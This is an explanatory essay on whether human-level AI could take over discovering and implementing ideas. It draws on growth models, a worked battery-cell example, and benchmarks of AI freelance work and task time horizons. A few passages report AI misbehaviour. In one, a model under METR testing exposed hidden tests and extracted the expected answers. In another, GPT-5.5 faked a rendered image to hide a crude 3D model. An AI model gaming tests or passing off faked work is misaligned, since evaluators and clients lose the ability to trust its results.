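# Can human-level AI replace people in discovering and implementing new ideas?

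## Why would growth depend on AI that can found companies, do research and run factories?

Long-run economic growth comes largely from people finding new ideas and putting them to use. That takes scientists, founders who build companies around discoveries, and engineers who work out how to manufacture the results at a price people will pay. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, but that it would first have to replace people in a very wide range of tasks. His examples were running start-ups, doing cutting-edge scientific research and making factories more efficient. If people were still needed for any task that the whole process depends on, they might hold growth back.

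World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as 30% a year, which doubles output every two to three years. He counts the spread of a technology as well as its invention, which is why founders and factory managers belong on his list beside scientists. Discovery, which means finding a new idea and showing that it is right, adds little to output until implementation turns the idea into goods, services or production methods that people use. Electrifying factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the pace it would have taken seven years.

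### More ideas, more people, more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, which isn't true of a machine or a worker. In his longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson takes this point from the economist Paul Romer and illustrates it with a solar panel design. Two factories can both use the design, but they can't both use the same worker at once. If a country copies every factory and every worker, output doubles without any new ideas, because the copies can use the existing ones. If the stock of ideas also doubles, each factory becomes more productive, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

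On this account, increasing returns drove a feedback loop for most of history, in which new ideas let the population grow and a larger population had new ideas faster. Davidson asks the reader to imagine that every 100 new ideas (a farming technique, a custom that keeps people healthier) allow the population to double. Starting ten thousand years ago, a small population takes 3,000 years to think of the first 100. The doubled population takes only 1,000 years to think of the next 100, and the 100 after that take 300 years. The numbers are invented, but historical growth accelerated in roughly this way. The annual growth rate took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few centuries to rise from there to 3%.

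The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas still raised incomes but no longer led to larger populations. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and income per head in the leading economies has since risen by a steady 2% or so a year. Davidson reads this as support for the theory, which implies that growth should have levelled off at about that time.

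The story is less certain before 1880. Davidson's best evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times, but five regions that also differed in many other ways are not enough to settle the question. Output figures for the ancient world are very uncertain, and Davidson concedes that most papers on long-run growth emphasize a single structural change around the industrial revolution. If those papers are right, history gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

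AI could close the loop again if AI systems find new ideas as well as people do. Some of those ideas would be better chip designs and more efficient software, which would let each computer run more AI systems. Others would create wealth, and owners would spend part of it on more computers. The additional AI systems would then find more ideas. Labour would again be what economists call "accumulable", meaning that a richer economy can make more of it, as it could when extra food meant extra people. But turning ideas into more AI systems also requires chip plants, power stations and the firms that build them, so an AI that could only do research would close only part of the loop.

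### Machines that pay for more machines

The other feedback loop needs no new ideas. Machines produce goods, the goods create wealth, and the wealth buys more machines. Davidson uses laptops to explain why this capital loop is weak today. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would help somewhat, but after ten billion, another billion would do almost nothing because nobody would be left to use them. But if we could also build AI systems that do any work a person could do with a laptop, an AI could use each new laptop, and there would be no shortage of workers.

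Suppose that machines do all the work, so that output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A measures how productive the technology is. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate s × A − δ. For illustration, if s is 25%, δ is 5% and A is 0.4, the economy grows by 5% a year. Doubling A raises growth to 15%, and doubling it again raises growth to 35%. A one-off improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an economy that depends on human workers it raises the level of output, but growth then returns to its earlier rate.

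Recent work has made this loop look stronger than it did in 2021. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The economists Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the growth models, find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Davidson, by contrast, had found that in the models he surveyed, automating only production or only research gave explosive growth for some realistic parameter values and not for others. In both accounts, automating production matters at least as much as automating research.

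### When ideas get harder to find

A common objection is that research no longer pays as it once did. Growth economists express this with an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new ideas. The simplest form, which Davidson uses, is

Ȧ = A^φ × X

A is again the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital combined. Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the amount by which A rises in a year. X is research effort, such as the number of scientists. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is above zero, earlier ideas help researchers find new ones. If it is below zero, progress gets harder because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

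Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, X ÷ A^(1−φ). A fixed number of scientists would produce steady growth forever if φ were 1, but if φ is below 1, their growth rate falls as A rises. This is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020, from about 80 years of US data, that φ is −2.1. The exponent 1−φ is then 3.1, so each time technology doubles, holding the growth rate steady takes 2^3.1, or nearly nine, times as much research. For technology to grow by 1% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by about 3% a year. Rich countries have managed roughly this for a century, but they cannot keep it up once populations stop growing. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which uses a similar model, reaches the same long-run result: population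 growth determines the growth rate, while saving more or putting a larger share of effort into research mainly changes the level that the economy reaches.

When AI systems do the research, X grows with the economy's capacity to build them, and the capital loop can make that capacity grow faster and faster. In the fully automated economy of the previous example, any continuing rise in A speeds up growth, however negative φ is. Davidson also points out that the economy-wide φ hides large differences between fields. Bloom and colleagues found 0.8 for a measure of computer hardware performance, and a separate estimate for machine-learning software was 0.85. At those values, each doubling of performance requires only 11 to 15% more research to keep progress at the same pace, and progress in both fields makes AI systems cheaper.

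The case is much weaker if AI takes over only research. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) in which machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. With φ below zero, growth in that model slows over time, even though no human researcher limits it. Davidson's most convincing reply, in his own view, is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated laboratories would eventually automate the factories too. This assumes that what the laboratories work out reaches the factories without long delay, which again requires implementation.

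### What makes a task essential

The few tasks that still need humans matter less if other work can easily substitute for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is high, more of one input easily makes up for less of the other.

Suppose a product takes two equally weighted tasks, design and installation. Machines do M units of design and people do P units of installation. In the standard formula, output is (½M^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 0.5, this reduces to 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/P). With one unit of each, output is 1. The machines then improve, so M rises while P stays at 1.

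| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the design work | Output with 100 times the design work | Ceiling on output | Output with 100 units of design and no installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 25 |

If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in design almost doubles output, but no further improvement can fully double it. If σ is 2, the same improvement multiplies output by 30, and the economy could do without the installers. The threshold is 1, below which every task is essential and the scarcest one largely determines total output. Many of the growth models that Davidson surveyed produce explosive growth once the elasticity between machines and human labour rises above 1.

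He illustrates the low case with a cheese sandwich. Machines make the bread and the cheese very quickly, but a person puts them together, so sandwiches come out only as fast as that person works. He adds that the person limits output only because customers want sandwiches. If they were happy to eat bread and cheese separately, the human step would stop mattering. So σ depends on what people want to buy as well as on engineering.

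Davidson explains in the same way why a century of automation has not made growth explode. Machines took over most of farming, food became plentiful, and people spent a shrinking share of their income on it. Further gains in farming then did little for total growth, which depended instead on work that machines had not taken over. On this view, AI would have a different effect only if it automated tasks much faster and more widely than earlier machines did.

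### The odds in 2021, and the work since

In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He multiplied two cautious figures, a chance above 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time and a chance above one third that explosive growth would follow. Human-level AI here means AI that can do any task a human worker can, at least as well and at no greater cost, though Davidson warned that the forecasts he used defined it in slightly different ways. His central estimate, which he called unstable, was higher, at about 25% in the summary and about 30% in the full report. He put the probability of stagnation, in which the world economy would take some 50 years to double, at 25% or more, with a central estimate of about 40%. Economists in the most thorough survey he could find were far more conservative, and all of them thought it 90% likely that income per head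 would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey had no question about explosive growth and did not prompt them to think about AI.

Davidson has since moved to the research organisation Forethought, where most of his work on growth concerns how fast the loops would run. According to Forethought's author page, *Tom Davidson*, he published several papers on the subject in 2025 and, in September 2026, an essay arguing that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not prevent it. In Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimated the probability that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself. They gave about 50% to AI improving its own software, 65% to AI improving chip technology and 80% to AI producing more chips, the loop that depends most on factories.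 Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, went on to argue that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories built with present-day physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year.

The newest paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), is in tension with the 2021 claim. It models an economy in which progress in one field of research raises the productivity of research in others. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, far less than "a very wide range of tasks". It still reaches a singularity, the point where growth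 becomes infinite, within six years. Human bottlenecks, essential tasks that still need people and so limit the speed of the whole, do not overturn this result provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much of the 2021 condition therefore still applies, because an economy that starts at 5% would have to get machines into its companies, laboratories and factories quickly.

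## Which tasks does it take to discover an idea and put it to use?

Running a start-up, doing research and improving a factory each consist of smaller tasks. AI may take over some of them years before others, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

### One battery cell, from problem to product

In an invented example, a university chemist notices a problem when a delivery firm tells her that its electric vans charge very slowly in winter. The problem raises several questions, about insulation, heated garages or the battery itself, and she has to choose one that she can answer and whose answer would matter. She picks the electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium ions between a cell's two electrodes. She hypothesizes that a certain additive will let the ions enter the electrode more easily at −20 °C.

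She designs an experiment with forty versions of the liquid. A student builds coin-sized test cells, then charges and discharges each several hundred times at cold and warm temperatures. Three versions do well, but their solvent also happened to be drier than the rest. The chemist repeats the test with equally dry solvent in every version. Two of the three now fail, and a second laboratory confirms the result for the third.

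She and a colleague build a prototype, a full-sized cell in a soft pouch. It swells because the additive gives off a little gas. The rigid steel case of a coin cell had hidden this. They work on the chemistry for another five months and then start a company. Investors won't put in money without a likely buyer, the likely buyer won't commit without samples, and samples cost money, so the founders work on all three at once. They hire an engineer who has run a coating line. A van maker agrees to buy but wants a flatter cell, so they have to redesign the cell and run more tests. To get it approved, they also have a safety laboratory crush, overheat and overcharge samples.

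Then the company builds its production line, finds suppliers and trains operators. In the first month the yield, the share of cells that pass inspection, is only 55%, and at that level each cell costs more than customers will pay. The engineers spend a year raising the yield to 92%. They also discover that the additive absorbs moisture from the factory air, so the chemist returns to the laboratory again. Finally, the van operators have to change how they work, because the new cell pays off only if depot managers rewrite the shifts so that vans charge for twenty minutes at midday. Some of the managers see no reason to do this.

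### Why the work keeps going back

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), Kline and Rosenberg argued that innovation usually starts with a design, not with research. They thought most people had been badly wrong, for decades after the Second World War, to picture it as a straight line from research to development, production and marketing. In their chain-linked model, a central chain runs from the design through development and production to marketing. People also pass information back from every stage to earlier ones, and from users to the designers of the next version, much as the van maker's request for a flatter cell reopened the design.

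Science runs alongside this chain. An engineer with a problem first uses what she already knows, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults experts. She begins new research only when all of these fail, because research is slow and expensive. That is how the moisture problem in the battery factory became a research project. In the model, scientific discoveries also occasionally start whole industries, as happened with semiconductors and lasers, and new products give scientists better instruments, such as the microscope, without which Pasteur could not have done his work.

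Part of the work in such a process is noticing that the plan was wrong. Kline and Rosenberg compare innovators to climbers who keep mistaking a shoulder of the mountain for the summit, because they see problem B only after solving problem A. *Modeling innovation, manufacturing, diffusion and adoption/rejection processes* (2005) describes weak links that are hard to identify and have large effects later in the process, as the damp additive did. An AI that did every task in the original plan would still need someone else to notice the plan's mistakes.

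The work continues after the product goes on sale. The economist John Enos studied four new oil-refining processes and found that later improvements cut costs considerably more per year than the first introduction had. Kline and Rosenberg add that American power stations burned 7 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than 0.9 in the 1960s, thanks to a long series of small changes that few people could name. Davidson's 2021 summary for Open Philanthropy gives the example of mobile phones. The first commercial model, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time after ten hours of charging. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones.

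### Research steps in two real fields

The steps inside research vary a great deal between fields. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists those of two typical projects. An economist who wants to use confidential US government data has to:

- think of a question and a statistical strategy for answering it
- propose the project to the Census Bureau and get its approval
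- gain access to a nearby Research Data Center
- learn how the databases are organised
- write the code for the analysis
- produce the findings, test how robust they are, and repeat
- complete the disclosure process before releasing results

Three of the seven steps concern permission or access, and better statistical reasoning would do little to shorten them.

Jones also lists the tasks involved in developing a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, then work out the structure and function of the protein involved, including how cells chemically modify the protein after building it. This can require electron microscopes, mass spectrometers and other specialised equipment. They then look for a compound that disrupts the process strongly enough and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures,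 made one of these steps vastly easier, but Jones judges that this has not, by itself, sped up drug design very much.

The number of tasks in a project also depends on who lists them. Jones discusses PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, or more than 400 per paper. A claim that AI can do 80% of the tasks in a field means little without the list of tasks, since each remaining task may be as small as writing a line of code or as large as running a clinical trial.

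Choosing what to study is especially easy to leave off such lists. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) treats new ideas mainly as combinations of old ones. Edison, for example, arrived at home electric lighting by combining his bulb with the existing idea of a gas network. There are almost endless combinations, so much of a researcher's skill lies in picking promising ones. AI can rank candidate molecules before anyone pays to test them, but according to studies the paper reviews, drug firms gain most when they have enough expertise to throw out the false positives. In another study it cites, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the first figure doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Still,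 the two figures together are a reason not to assume that more papers mean better questions.

### Three reasons why a task may need a person

When people say that a task needs a human, they may mean that nothing works without the task, that machines cannot yet do it, or that people insist on a person doing it. Different changes would make each of these claims false.

Jones suggests testing whether a task is essential by asking whether failure at that task alone would ruin the whole project. A battery that fails only its fire test is worthless, so fire safety is essential. Machines can do some essential tasks, such as charging and discharging test cells, which an automatic rig does. A task is a human bottleneck only if it is essential and machines either cannot do it or people won't let them.

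Raising money is a harder case because the battery start-up would fail without it, but the chemist wouldn't have needed investors if she had worked for a large battery maker with its own research budget. Fundraising is essential to one way of organising the work, just as Census approval is essential to one source of data. Before counting such a task as a bottleneck, we should check whether people could rearrange the work to avoid it.

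Some tasks are slow no matter who does them, which is easy to mistake for a limit of machines. Suppose the van maker wants evidence that the cell will last eight years. Even at high temperatures, which speed up ageing, the test takes many months. A person could not finish it sooner, so an AI that is only as good as a person would not save any time. The test is needed because no theory yet predicts ageing from the cell's recipe. Kline and Rosenberg described the same lack of theory in the 1980s for jet-engine combustion chambers, new alloys and drugs, where designers had to build something, test it and try again. AI could shorten the wait by supplying such a theory, but that is much harder than running the test.

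In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) separates work that a computer could do in principle from work that is worth giving to one. If an AI could match the factory's best yield engineer only by using computers that cost more than her salary, the company would keep the engineer. The AI would not be human-level at her job, because it would fail the condition on cost.

Restrepo doubts that **people will insist on a person** for long. He asks who would still choose a human therapist over an AI that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He models the human touch as a gap in quality that enough computing power can make up for.

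This seems right where people want a human because they expect a better result, but not where they object to the result itself. Kline and Rosenberg recall that Edison's first invention counted votes in Congress almost instantly, and that several congressmen told him they wanted no such thing, so a faster machine would not have helped. Shipping containers needed only simple changes to ships and docks, and the main barrier was resistance from the unions. The depot managers in the battery example could belong to either group. Better evidence may persuade them if they doubt that the cell works, but improving the cell won't help if they dislike the new shifts. Laws that reserve a task for a person are a third case, because customers cannot waive them even when they are satisfied with the result.

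### Which work could stay scarce for ever?

Restrepo also divides work into two kinds by its role in long-run economic growth. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and making decisions, while supplementary work may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

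He then assumes that AI becomes able to do all work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. This is a weaker condition than human-level AI, because the computing may cost more than a person's wage. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. He argues that because human labour is limited, the value of any bottleneck work done only by people would climb until even a very expensive machine was worth using.

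Restrepo's bottleneck work includes more than essential tasks. In the earlier example, design and installation had an elasticity of 2, and output did not fall to zero without installers. With one unit of each, extra installation adds to output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. With 100 units of design and still one unit of installation, the rate is 2.75, and with 10,000 units of design it is about 25. The rate keeps rising without limit as design increases, so installation is bottleneck work by Restrepo's definition, even though the economy could do without it.

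Restrepo's distinction is less useful for judging the next few decades. Customer support may well be supplementary for an economy that grows without limit, but if the battery company's first buyers cannot get help with a faulty pack, they may go back to their old supplier and delay the new cell's spread by years. Restrepo offers his examples only as illustrations, and he expects the boundary to depend on what people want in the future.

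### How much growth comes from formal research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most economic growth comes from sources other than research and development (R&D). If so, AI that could do only R&D might not be enough. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker, and about 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP). Privately financed R&D accounted for only 0.2 of those 0.8 points by official estimates, and Erdil and Barnett use a separate study to attribute about as much again to public R&D. Formal R&D then explains half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. They attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the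 spread of known methods.

The one-fifth figure is probably too low. Firms buy much of their new equipment, such as a coating line for a new battery, because research has made it worth buying. In the standard growth model, a rise in TFP leads to more investment, and its eventual effect on labour productivity is the rise divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.6, R&D's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or roughly a third of the total, so most of the growth still comes from other sources.

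Erdil and Barnett consider the objection that the data miss the wider benefits of research. They reply that even if R&D caused all TFP growth, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply that 1% more research would eventually raise output by about 0.3%, against 0.6% for 1% more labour of all kinds. This comparison favours broad automation if AI can supply any amount of both. While AI workers are scarce, however, the cost of each increase also matters. By Erdil and Barnett's own count, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so adding 1% to research is far cheaper. Even on their lower estimate, which puts the effect of 1% more R&D at about a fifth of that of 1% more labour, an extra dollar spent on research labour adds roughly four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour elsewhere.

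The firm that pays for the research keeps only part of this gain, which is one reason Erdil and Barnett expect companies to use AI mostly for other work. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study of 17 innovations in which the median return was about 56% for society and 25% before tax for the firm.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research early. Of the 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that six need only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The others require laboratory skills, equipment or long-running coordination. An AI that could do all 14 could already do most ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett's classifications are guesses, and medical science is an unusually physical field. However, they report a similar pattern across 12 research occupations whose tasks an AI model classified.

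A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts much of this but treats AI research as an exception because AI researchers are expensive, few regulations would hinder automation, and AI companies know the work and keep detailed records of it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. The reply adds that governments may automate chip design and weapons research first to increase national power, even if broad automation would do more for growth. A comment below it objects that GDP is the wrong measure for some research, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output.

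A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation* raises a different objection, that past returns to research reflect human limits. A scientist takes 28 years to raise and train and can think hard for only a few hours a day, and the firms that adopt new ideas have few people who can understand them and fit them into existing work. AI might lift both limits, and then the historical share would be a poor guide to what automated research could do. But the second limit is on implementation, so lifting it requires AI outside the laboratory as well.

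One of the two authors replied in the same discussion that their claim covers only R&D, not technological progress as a whole, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and the people who put inventions to use. This narrower claim fits well with Davidson's view.

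## What would an AI need in order to replace a person at these tasks?

An AI can help with a task, do the task, or replace the worker. If an AI summarised electrolyte research for the chemist in the battery example, it would be helping, because she would still have to design the experiment. If it designed an experiment that her student could run without changes, it would have done that task. To replace her, it would also have to choose the problem, suspect the dry solvent, talk to investors and deal with whatever went wrong next.

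AI that helps workers can reduce how many are needed without replacing them all. Suppose AI halves the time that ten engineers spend on 60% of their work. The team saves 30% of its hours, so seven engineers can do what ten did, but the work still stops if all seven leave. People stop being a bottleneck only when machines can do the essential task on their own.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) that use commercially valuable digital work. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on these benchmarks improve. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

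### Delivering finished work

One of the three, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and include animations, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

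When the index came out in 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Scale Labs leaderboard at 21.25%, which means it still failed on almost four projects in five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 20.83%, one project behind out of 240, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was at 17.92%.

Better test conditions account for part of the rise. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% with a limit of $150, while other models had a limit of $50. Each system also had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications.

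An AI could get a perfect score on the index and still be unable to do much of what a founder or factory engineer does, because the index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

### Staying reliable over a long project

Suppose a project has 50 steps that must all go right, and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. But a project of 500 steps succeeds only about 61% of the time, even at 99.9% per step.

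This treats every error as fatal, but people make many mistakes in a long project and catch most of them in time. If the AI still errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The 50-step project then succeeds 95% of the time, as it would if the AI made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

Some errors are hard to notice while doing the work. The chemist could have repeated her coin-cell tests for years without finding the gas, because the steel case hid it. AI systems also tend to overrate their own output, as the Center for AI Safety found with the freelance projects. The Center got better results by adding a separate AI critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision.

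The best-known measurements of reliability on long tasks are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a given probability. METR times hired professionals on most of its software tasks, runs each AI six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

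The newest measurements are from November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate, so "can finish" probably means about half the time.

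The longest time horizons are best treated as rough. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already pointed out that the latest models failed few of those tasks, which leaves little data for fitting the upper end of the curve. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, but people's times on them are estimates. The update also describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

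Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model submitted code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for replacing a person. If the chance of a fatal error were the same in every hour of work, a system that completed 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

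The real gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be wider than random slips would produce. The first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. Uneven ability would explain so large a difference. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates. It publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

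Software tasks with automatic scoring are also a favourable case for AI. METR's update included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. We therefore can't infer much from a week-long horizon in software about how long a task AI could manage in fundraising or factory design.

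Even within software and AI research, agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone on the company's own research tasks completed an estimated 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a point, but METR's benchmark hours may not be comparable with the company's. METR counts the time a skilled person new to the project would need, and someone who already knows the project may need far less.

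Longer tasks may not settle the question. A METR staff member wonders in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* whether a time horizon still works for projects of several weeks. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but people usually divide a project of many weeks into parts that several people can do at once.

### Learning on the job

METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who has run the battery company's coating line for a year might do it in twenty minutes, because she has seen the same streak in the coating before and remembers which pump caused it. To replace her, an AI would have to match her current ability rather than a new hire's.

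Written records can supply part of this knowledge. The AI would have to learn the rest while working and remember it months later. It would also need to recognise when it lacks a fact and ask the right person. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench measures this ability. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% on it and GPT-6 Astra about 65%. Asking only partly solves the problem, because if the AI forgets the answers, an experienced engineer has to stay on to give them again.

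An AI that retained what it learned would have an advantage over any employee, because the company could copy the AI to every production line but has to train each new engineer separately.

### Working with physical things

All these tests take place on a computer. An AI that could do all the chemist's thinking would still need a person or a machine to fill the coin cells and cut open the swollen pouch. A robot would have to see what it was handling, judge how hard to grip and recover when something slipped. Sometimes a simpler machine is enough, like the rig that charges and discharges test cells, but people have to design each one for a single task.

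Failed attempts are more expensive in physical work, since a bad cut destroys the sample. Idle time also raises the cost of each hour a robot works. A hypothetical $100,000 robot costs $5 an hour if it works 20,000 hours before it wears out, but $20 an hour if the laboratory has only 5,000 hours of work for it before it becomes obsolete. A company can avoid this problem with software by renting it by the minute.

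### Being worth the money

Whether anyone will use a capable machine depends on its price. Jones states the condition for adopting one at a single task. Let m be the amount of the task that a machine does in an hour, µ (mu) the cost of that hour, H the amount that a person does in an hour and w the person's wage. A research team uses the machine when

m/µ ≥ H/w

To replace a person, an AI must produce at least as much per dollar as the person does. An AI that costs a tenth of the wage needs to be only a tenth as productive. Cheaper computing can therefore raise the automation share even if the AI's ability doesn't improve, and the same AI may be worth using in a high-wage laboratory but not in a low-wage one. An experienced engineer is harder to replace than a new hire because she is more productive (her H is higher).

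A cost comparison between a person and an AI is fair only if their work is of the same quality, so the AI's cost has to include checking its work and retrying when it fails. Suppose a person does a task for $80. An AI attempt costs $5, checking it costs $40, and half the attempts succeed. Each attempt then costs $45 with checking. A success takes two attempts on average, so it costs $90, which is more than paying the person.

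| Change to the example | Cost of each success |
|---|---|
| None | $90 |
| AI attempts cost nothing | $80 |
| 90% of attempts succeed | $50 |
| Checking costs $10 | $30 |

Even a free AI would only draw level with the person. Cheaper checking or fewer failures would do far more.

The table assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. GPT-5's results suggest that this is often wrong, because it failed some tasks on every attempt. If the person takes over after one failed attempt, the average cost is $5 + $40 + half of $80, or $85, which is still more than the $80 for the person to do the task alone. But if the company could tell in advance which tasks the AI always gets right, it could give those to the AI without checking the results, for $5 each.

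Checking would be cheaper if another AI could do it, but the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the freelance projects is not reliable enough for a client to use in deciding whether to accept a piece of work. The Center calibrated the judge on earlier AI models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Spotting the fake required opening the 3D file in the right software, and operating such software is one of the things AI systems still do worst. The judge is still useful for tracking progress, because it ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

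Repairing an AI's work can take as long as checking it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026) describes an editor who spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck of about 100, correcting extra fingers and people with two left feet. Freelancers in the same report said such repairs can take as much work as starting again. These complaints come from people hired because the AI had failed, so we can't infer from them how often it fails.

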